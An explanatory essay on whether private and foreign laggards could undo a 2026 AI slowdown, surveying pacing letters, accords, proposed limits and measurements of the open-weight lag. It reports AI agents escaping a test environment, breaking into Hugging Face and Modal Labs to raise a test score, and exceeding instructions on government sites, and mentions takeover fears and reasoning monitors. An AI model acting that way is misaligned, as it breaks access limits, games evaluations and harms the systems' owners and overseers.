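# If the leading AI developers slow down, can private developers undo it?

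## What is the worry, and who counts as a private laggard?

An AI slowdown is a deliberate reduction in how fast developers make AI models more capable. It is unilateral when some developers, or those in one country, slow down without the agreement of the rest. In 2026 the idea spread from campaigners to the industry. In July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, popularised the word "pacing", which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without halting training.

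The usual objection to a slowdown is that a rival, nearly always named as China, will keep going and overtake those who slow down. Another version is that private actors, such as a start-up, a publisher of free models, a billionaire or a network of volunteers, might carry on and reach the same dangerous capabilities a little later. The leading companies would then have given up money and position for very little.

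### Frontier models and what it takes to make one

The frontier is the set of most capable AI models at a given time. The leaders are the developers who build them, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026. A laggard is a developer behind the frontier that does not take part in the slowdown. A laggard is private if it is a company, an individual, a non-profit or an informal group rather than a government project. The lag is the time between when a capability first appears at the frontier and when a given laggard reaches it.

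A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers feed the model text, compare its prediction of the next token (a fragment of a word) with the real one, and adjust the parameters to improve the prediction. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as programming, rewarding answers that pass a check. When the finished model runs, the computer uses the function to calculate the next token from the input text, and the parameters don't change.

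All this work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. (Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which is a speed.) As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token, and running the model takes about two. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip doing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 380 years to train it, and ten thousand such chips would need two weeks. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, less than half a second of one chip's arithmetic, although a large model may need several chips just to hold its parameters.

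Training a model costs much more than running it, so it matters a great deal whether the developer publishes the trained model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes it as AI "you can run yourself provided you have the hardware". Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, likens such a model to a published recipe and a closed one like ChatGPT to a restaurant dish, but weights are closer to the cooked dish, since a person who downloads them gets the product of the training but not necessarily the data, code or know-how to train something better.

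### Three kinds of unilateral slowdown

People use "unilateral" for at least three arrangements, and private laggards matter to a different degree in each.

One company can slow down alone. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. It paused training for two weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026). When only one company slows down, private laggards hardly matter, because the other leaders are closer to the next capability and will usually reach it first.

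The leading companies can also agree to slow down together without binding the developers behind them. An appeal on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier laboratories to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties can verify. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), makes coordination among companies in democratic countries the second step of a three-step plan, and concedes that some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. The step Anthropic took on its own in September, admitting outside evaluators, does not by itself slow development. The objection from private laggards is strongest against a pact among the leading companies, because it would not bind the firms just behind them.

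Finally, one country can slow its own companies by law. A US statute could cover both the leading developers and domestic start-ups, so the remaining laggards would mostly be foreign. mtslive's *America First* considers whether slowing American companies alone might be enough, since if Chinese models improve largely by borrowing from American ones, slowing the American ones could slow both. The piece calls this argument speculation.

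Most advocates of a halt want none of these. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes the campaign group PauseAI, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the researcher David Krueger, who all reject the idea of one country pausing alone. The unilateral cases still deserve attention because a treaty may never be agreed, and a pact among a few companies is easier to arrange.

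### The objection in five premises

Written out as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. Some private actor will not join the slowdown.
2. That actor can reach the capability that the leaders wanted to delay.
3. It can do so soon enough to matter.
4. Nobody will stop it.
5. The result is no safer than if the leaders had carried on.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first premise, because a single refusal makes it true. The evidence is a list of who has signed what and who keeps building.

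Whether a laggard can reach a dangerous capability depends on which capability is meant. The July letter is about the automation of AI research. Amodei's fear is more concrete. He wrote in September that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A laggard that offers a decent coding assistant a year late has reached neither. The evidence for this premise is what such actors have built so far, how much compute they can pay for, and how fast better methods are cutting the compute that a given capability requires.

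"Soon enough" must also be defined, most naturally by the time that the leaders hoped to gain by slowing down. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if it is spent on alignment (getting models to do what their makers intend). A laggard that reaches those capabilities three months after the leaders would have without slowing down removes most of that gain, while one that arrives three years after removes none of it. Measured lags are the obvious evidence, but they come from a period in which the leaders were racing and the laggards could watch them. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives an example. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked at scale, and four months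 later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind. We don't know how long DeepSeek would have taken without o1 as a target. The premise about timing therefore needs evidence of how much laggards depend on the leaders, as well as how far behind they are.

The premise that nobody will stop the laggard depends on which governments have jurisdiction over the developer, its chips, its data centres and its investors, and on whether they would use their powers.

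The premise that the world ends up no safer does not follow from the other four. If a laggard reaches the dangerous capability eight months later than the leaders would have, the slowdown has gained eight months. The world is no safer only if that time was useless, or if the laggard is so much more careless than the leaders that its carelessness cancels the gain. The charge of carelessness has some merit. Hajdari reports, citing industry observers, that many Chinese laboratories lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. A developer that publishes its weights also cannot recall them. But Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, argues in the same article that openness makes models safer, since outsiders can audit them and find their flaws. The "no safer" premise has the least measurement behind it. Testing it means comparing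 two futures, and the available evidence consists of safety records, tests of released models and a good deal of judgement.

A weaker form of the objection, without the last premise, is only that private laggards make a slowdown less valuable than it looks. This is much easier to defend, and it leaves open how much less valuable the slowdown would be.

### The private actors

Venture-funded start-ups are the most numerous serious candidates. They can hire experienced researchers and rent computers, but they have to keep persuading investors to fund them. In August, PYMNTS's *AI Startups Try to Counter Chinese Models as VC Interest Wanes* (2026) described American start-ups racing to build open-weight rivals to the Chinese models despite a lack of interest from venture capital. Not everyone at these start-ups wants to race. Willison lists Ilya Sutskever of the start-up Safe Superintelligence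 among the signatories of the July letter.

Large technology firms just behind the leaders have far more money, and chips of their own. Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, are the obvious American cases. Whether they count as laggards depends on their conduct. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that Meta's chief scientist had signed the letter in July and that xAI was conspicuously missing. But in September Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, responded favourably to Amodei's plan, as Karpf (2026) recorded in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. A firm of this size that joined a pact would stop being a laggard, and one that caught up and refused to join would be a holdout at the frontier, which is a harder problem.

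Open-weight publishers overlap with both groups, because the label describes what a developer does with a model, not who pays for it. They still deserve their own category because every other laggard can build on the models they publish, whereas a closed laggard adds just one more developer near the frontier. Arbel and Tokson mention, for example, that DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 on Llama, whose weights Meta had published.

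A wealthy individual who wants a frontier model but has no laboratory must hire researchers and secure chips, so the project soon resembles a start-up with a single investor. However, the shortage of venture capital that may hold back an ordinary start-up would not hold back an owner who expects no return.

Non-profits and volunteer networks have skill and enthusiasm but little hardware. The best-known example is EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as a group of volunteers on a chat server. People worry about such groups because of decentralised training, in which computers in many places train one model over ordinary internet connections. This could in principle let thousands of small owners pool their computers instead of using a data centre.

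### Chinese companies, and the rival state

Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, both private firms, are the hard case. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked above most of the American leaders' available models, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026). Anthropic has accused both companies of breaking its rules through industrial-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. So far they look like commercial followers short of resources, much like a start-up in California. But the United States cannot pass a law that binds a company in Beijing. It can threaten sanctions, as it did that July, or withhold chips, but these measures are less precise than a law. The Chinese state already has some control over the companies. Hajdari notes that the government reviews the safety and content of their models before release,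 but not the changes that anyone makes to them later.

It makes sense to count private Chinese companies as private laggards, but to assess the assumption that nobody will stop them separately from the same assumption about a firm in San Francisco. If Beijing took over a company's research or gave it the computing power of a national programme, that company would become part of a government project, and the familiar argument about a rival state would apply to it.

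That argument is about a different danger. Amodei's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) distinguishes the two dangers more clearly than most discussions do. His primary concern is that an authoritarian government builds more powerful models than the United States has and uses them for permanent military superiority or repression. He says that whether the weights are open is irrelevant to this concern. The misuse of models for cyberattacks or biological attacks is a separate worry. A start-up or a volunteer network could contribute to that misuse, or lose control of a model, but it has no army and no population to repress.

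Most of the debate does not separate the two objections. Arbel and Tokson collect examples from American politics, including Vice President Vance's warning that after a pause for safety Americans could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." and Senator Ted Cruz's call in May 2025 to outrace China. Amodei held in January 2026 that slowing was essentially impossible because autocracies would carry on, as Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. When he changed his mind in September and asked companies to slow down, the replies again concerned a rival country. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Axios' *AI labs face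 prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* puts both objections in one sentence: a slowdown would cede the frontier to China, and China's open-weight models are pushing advanced capabilities beyond the control of any company or government. The second objection applies equally to open-weight models released in the United States.

Even the pooling of home computers, the form of AI development least like a state programme, has come up as a way for China to evade a treaty. A reader of Astral Codex Ten imagined China doing so with an update to the messaging app WeChat that reserved two per cent of every phone's battery for AI training. Other readers doubted that phones could do it, because training large models requires a lot of memory and a fast network. Their doubts apply equally to a volunteer network with no government behind it.

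## Who agreed to slow down in 2026, and who is not covered?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no leading developer stopped. Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about misaligned agents. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

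By the summer of 2026, he and many others in the industry had changed their minds and now supported slowing down. Hardly any of the letters, essays and declarations that followed oblige anyone to build more slowly.

### The July letter

*Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It had 1,134 signatories that day, all employees of companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). By 2 August it had 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Some signatories worked at the venture-funded start-ups Thinking Machines and Inherent Laboratories, so support for pacing extends to the staff of companies that might otherwise be laggards.

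But an employee's signature does not bind the employer, and Nolan reported that the letter asked only for the means to slow down later. OpenAI's official response, reproduced by the blogger Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, was just as conditional. The company said that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to work on the necessary mechanisms with the US government, other laboratories and the open-source community.

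Bringing in that last group may be difficult. Shortly before the July letter, another open letter defended open-weight models as part of a long tradition of building on existing technology. Willison noticed that Anthropic, the company most associated with pacing, had not signed it.

### Amodei's September plan and the replies

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI models were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face break-in, which he thought every frontier company should treat as its own.

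The first of Amodei's three steps is to admit embedded evaluators. A team from an outside organisation, such as METR, gets ongoing, employee-level access to the company. It checks whether the company follows its own safety practices, reports incidents, and helps judge whether models are aligned by examining the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. Without such access, outsiders could not tell whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of the other frontier companies. By November it had begun working with evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

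In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. No one is yet bound by either step, and the second would not cover companies behind the frontier.

On 11 September Bloomberg reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff the company was open to slowing down if other leading laboratories did the same, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). A few days later he accepted that moving the company's focus towards safety would have downsides, but said they would be worth accepting to maintain confidence in American developers, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) recounts. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically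 On Team Humanity'* reports that he also backed independent auditors and shared standards, but insisted that pacing did not mean stopping and warned against concentrating AI power in a few hands. Musk also responded favourably, but neither man's approval amounted to a pledge. Musk's response mattered because xAI is rich enough to take advantage of a slowdown by the others.

### The White House Accord and the Paris declaration

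On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and reports that Anthropic and Nvidia also attended the White House meeting. The administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

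The accord includes companies that a slowdown would need to cover, such as Meta and xAI, which could close a gap quickly. Both accepted some outside scrutiny, and Amodei sees steps in the accord similar to his embedded evaluators. But the companies did not promise to build more slowly. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Days earlier, Trump had told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", although he had just agreed with President Xi to share information about AI dangers.

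The Paris declaration, also known as the Paris Call, followed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text and the signatories. Nine governments signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Nine companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

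Developers who signed promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified outsiders "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The commitment closest to a slowdown requires each developer to be able to restrict, pause or shut down the models under its control, even during training, but does not require it to do so. The text contains no deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

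Still, Paris brought in developers that the White House did not, including Mistral and Cohere, which build language models behind the frontier. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models. The signatories acknowledged the risk of "abliteration", which means editing a downloaded model's weights so it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They want to address that risk while preserving the benefits of open weights, but did not agree on how. Google, Meta, xAI, the Chinese developers, and the American and Chinese governments did not join.

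### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a way to decide when developers should stop and wait. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for measuring progress by how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. At each point in a test document the model gives a probability *p* to the token that really comes next. Over *N* tokens the loss is

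L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to the power L. Better predictions mean a lower loss. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when this figure reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He doesn't know what the capabilities will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them. He therefore wants developers to commit to not crossing a first limit until they reach a concrete safety milestone, such as a successor to the present monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Further limits would follow. To start this process, he published OpenAI's figures, and admitted that this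 gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

Davidmanheim objects that developers split text into tokens differently. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 1,000 on the same document. If one developer's method produces 1,250 tokens and the other's produces 1,600, their losses per token are 0.8 and about 0.63. Under a limit of 0.7, the first developer could continue and the second would have to stop. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to any limit than they are. A fairly simple fix is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements besides perplexity.

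Preventing developers from gaming the limit is harder. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly, so it would appear to be well short of the limit. They examined a simple version of the proposal, in which developers train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months, and judged it good but worse than other ways of pacing. Pachocki himself concedes, among other weaknesses, that the measure misses advances made after pretraining.

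This omission matters a great deal for private laggards. A start-up that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on programming or mathematics does no pretraining of its own, so a limit on pretraining loss would barely affect it even if it had signed up. A fixed limit also lets every signatory that has not reached it continue at full speed while the leaders wait.

### Amodei's November essay

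On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), the speed limit would require a developer that had trained a much more capable frontier model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. Government agencies could also block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

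The waiting period applies to frontier models, so a domestic company well behind the frontier could use its latest model for research without waiting. But a capability threshold would cover that company once its models reached the threshold, even if other companies had reached it first.

Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but is much less impressed by Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front to set a good example. He thinks this strategy encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence, and that Anthropic's example is still "woefully inadequate".

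On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own starting point for shared safety standards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", though it also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. By then the leaders of the two companies were publicly asking for similar things, but they had not signed a pact with each other to slow down.

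### Who is left out

| Initiative in 2026 | Who has committed | To what | Enforcement | Who stands outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 28 July | Employees, as individuals | Nothing; they ask the US government for help | None | Every company, as a company |
| Embedded evaluators, September | Anthropic | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Voluntary | All other developers |
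| White House Accord, 29 September | Six large companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | Voluntary; legal force under consideration | Start-ups; European and Chinese developers |
| Paris declaration, 9 November | Nine governments, nine companies | Disclosure, some outside testing, the ability to shut models down | No penalties or deadlines | Google, Meta, xAI, Chinese developers, most start-ups |
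| Common limits on loss, 22 November | Nobody yet | A proposed point at which to stop and wait | None yet | Every developer, until some agree |
| Five legislative principles, 30 November | Nobody yet | Proposed duties, a waiting period, power to block models | Would be US law | Foreign developers, even if it passed |
| Waiting period, 30 November | Anthropic | 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | Voluntary | All other developers |

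Anthropic's waiting period is the only entry in the table that already limits the pace of capability research, and the limit is small. Amodei calls it an experiment. A company that trained four frontier models in a year would go without its newest model for a total of eight weeks, during which its researchers could still use the previous one.

Moonshot, DeepSeek, Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence have signed neither the accord nor the Paris declaration, although people at the last two companies signed the July letter. None of these arrangements includes volunteer networks or wealthy individuals. The objection's first premise, that some private actor will not join, is therefore correct at present, but in a rather trivial sense, since there is not yet a collective slowdown to join.

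### The delays that took place

The companies that talked about slowing down did delay some of their own work. OpenAI stopped first, in July, after the Hugging Face break-in. The agents had also hacked into a second company, Modal Labs, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Axios reported that Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Accounts differ on how long the pause lasted. One puts it at two weeks, but *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) still described the company on 18 August, four weeks after it disclosed the break-in, as having paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety.

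A second pause began in late September. OpenAI had just disclosed that over the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal government websites. In one case they found developer keys for Department of Education data, and in another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company set no date for resuming and would do so only when confident that it had additional safeguards. It also expected to "hit pause" again.

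Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, not in response to an incident. It will wait longer if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). According to Slashdot's extract, more than 100 technical employees moved from capability work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expects it to recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. The next model should then arrive less than six weeks later than it otherwise would have, unless Anthropic extends the delay.

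Stolen weights would give a laggard a trained model without the cost of training it, so the security work is directly relevant to the objection. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make theft harder, some laggards could end up further behind than if there had been no delay.

### Why these delays cannot test the objection

Six weeks is a long time for Anthropic, because the leading American companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart". So if one of them pauses, the main effect may be that another takes the lead, and a start-up trying to reach the frontier would still have just as far to go.

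The models that outsiders released around these dates are also weak evidence about the effect of the pauses. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, the month of OpenAI's first pause, but it must have done most of the training earlier. A developer that was behind and decided in August to exploit the pause would have needed time to raise money, find chips, train a model and test it. It would have released any resulting model long after OpenAI resumed work, when it would be hard to separate the effect of the pause from everything else that had happened since.

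During the pauses, followers could also still study and imitate existing models. OpenAI, for example, stopped training new models but kept the ones it had already released available. In a long slowdown, followers would eventually run out of new frontier models to learn from, so the pauses are weak evidence of what would happen in one.

Testing whether laggards would soon catch up or stall once they had nobody to follow would require all the leaders to slow down together, for longer than the gap between them and the laggards. Even if every leader had stopped completely for six weeks, a laggard four months behind and moving at its usual speed would still have been about two and a half months behind, which would be consistent with either view.

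## How far behind are the best open-weight models?

A lag of four months, as in the last example, is a common estimate for the best open-weight models. But estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to about ten months, mostly because people measure the lag in different ways.

### Points and months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a way of scoring the answers, and an index combines several benchmark scores into one number. People measure the gap on an index either in points, as the difference between the scores of the best closed and best open-weight models on a given date, or in months, as the time since a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score.

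The gap in points and the gap in time can diverge because progress comes in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scores 150 from 1 January until 1 July, when a new one scores 160. On 1 August a company publishes an open-weight model that scores 151. It is nine points but only one month behind the frontier, because no closed model reached 151 before July. If it had scored one point lower, it would have been seven months behind, because a closed model already scored 150 in January.

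Real models show the same effect. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had first reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier. Kimi was therefore 31 points and about three months behind the frontier, while Ergo was only 14 points behind Kimi but nearly three months further back.

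The time lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. Twenty-nine days later it was 93 days behind, although its score hadn't changed.

All these figures measure past lags. Leaders who are thinking of slowing down want to know when somebody else will reach the capability they are delaying. For that they need the forward-looking lag, which is the time laggards will need to reach today's frontier. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that estimating this lag requires a forecast. Past lags are a reasonable guide to it only if laggards keep improving at their recent pace.

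### Measurements of general capability

The research group Epoch AI has estimated the gap twice with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index assumes that each model has a single capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The predicted score on the benchmark is then

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. With a slope of 0.1, a model ten points above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a steeper slope would widen the gap between the two scores. Epoch AI fits the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so it can compare models that have not taken the same tests.

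In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. The lag varied widely. Open-weight models took about 14 months to catch up with OpenAI's GPT-4, which they did with DeepSeek-V2, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model for seven weeks.

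The second estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and counted back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for noise, it redrew the benchmark scores at random many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these trials. The average lag was four months, and the average gap was 8 points (90 per cent interval 7 to 11).

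The 5 per cent rule favours the open-weight models. Epoch AI notes that the lag would be six months if an open-weight model had to score higher outright. The 8-point gap fits six months better. According to scaling01, OpenAI's scores have been rising by about 14 ECI points a year and Anthropic's by about 18, excluding a model that Anthropic restricted. At those rates, a gain of 8 points takes five to seven months.

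Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period, because developers work on each benchmark until the best models score close to the maximum. So they divided the history of language models into three eras, chose tests typical of each, and ran most of the tests themselves. For each era, they measured how long open-weight models took to match an early closed model.

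In the first era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 on a combined scale, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Open-weight models closed that gap in July 2024, with Llama 3.1 405B. In the second era, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up. In the third, the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months.

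Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open-weight models take to match closed ones halves with each era. Three eras are not much to base a trend on, and the result depends on the choice of closed model. If GPT-5.2 represents the agent era, the time fell from 8.5 months to six, well short of halving. By the time an open-weight model matches an early model of an era, the leaders have usually released better ones.

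The evaluator METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. From this data, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) calculated in September that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones. In its fit, the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the best closed model can handle tasks about 1.74 times (2^(4.4/5.5)) as long as the best open-weight model.

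### Measurements in cybersecurity

A model can be dangerous without matching the best models at everything, so the lag in hacking ability is worth estimating separately. In May, Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested this directly. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking into a website. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The institute also put models in a simulated company network where an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in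 that test as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older.

AISI therefore gives a range of four to seven months, down from six to ten in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025. It considers the network attacks weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them and because a model that gets stuck may either not know how to do the next step or have lost track of a long plan. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also assessed GLM-5.2, and judged that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but that it was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

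Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in August. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that its score on a cybersecurity version of the ECI matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier.

Anthropic's account makes the gap sound smaller. In April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated, complete cyberattack tools on its own, and gave only trusted defenders access. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 also had strong abilities of this kind. This doesn't contradict Barry's figure, because two models can both build such tools while one does so much more reliably.

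### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of index can change the answer by months for the same model, and so can the choice of subject.

| Open-weight model | Shorter estimate | Longer estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Epoch AI: level with the frontier | Raschka: 71 days |
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Raschka: 130 days | Cloutier and colleagues: not yet level with o1; an updated R1 caught up 8.5 months after o1-preview |
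| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: about 1.5 months | scaling01, on the ECI: about 5 months |

The two figures for Kimi K3 date from the days after Moonshot announced it. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the Intelligence Index, and Kimi K3 is very good at both. Hard benchmarks such as FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, count for more in the ECI. Kimi K3 did worse on FrontierMath than a seven-month-old OpenAI model. scaling01 therefore sees the Intelligence Index as a measure of everyday usefulness, not general capability. An index weighted towards programming understates the gap in general capability.

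However, the employees who signed the July letter were worried about the automation of AI research, much of which is programming. Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which researchers need for their experiments. For that worry, the relevant gap may be closer to 1.5 months than to five.

Another reason for the spread is that developers can tune a model to a public benchmark by training it on similar tasks. All of them do this to some extent, but Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, suspects that the Chinese open-weight developers do it slightly more because they want to appear close behind the leaders. Private benchmarks are harder to tune for because outsiders cannot see the questions. Across 17 benchmarks, the lag in the spring of 2026 was roughly four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones, so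 public tests may understate the gap by almost half. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model doing the same, measured at a series of scores usually five percentage points apart.

Open-weight models also tend to do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Lambert says they are very far behind on WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The gap can be even larger with very long documents. According to Mozilla, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 per cent on a test of finding several facts in a text of a million tokens.

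The open-weight Kimi K3 has a higher combined score than Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, but their firm prefers Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it. Lambert warns against dismissing the open-weight models as merely tuned for tests. He calls them strong and notes that they do surprisingly well on many obscure tests.

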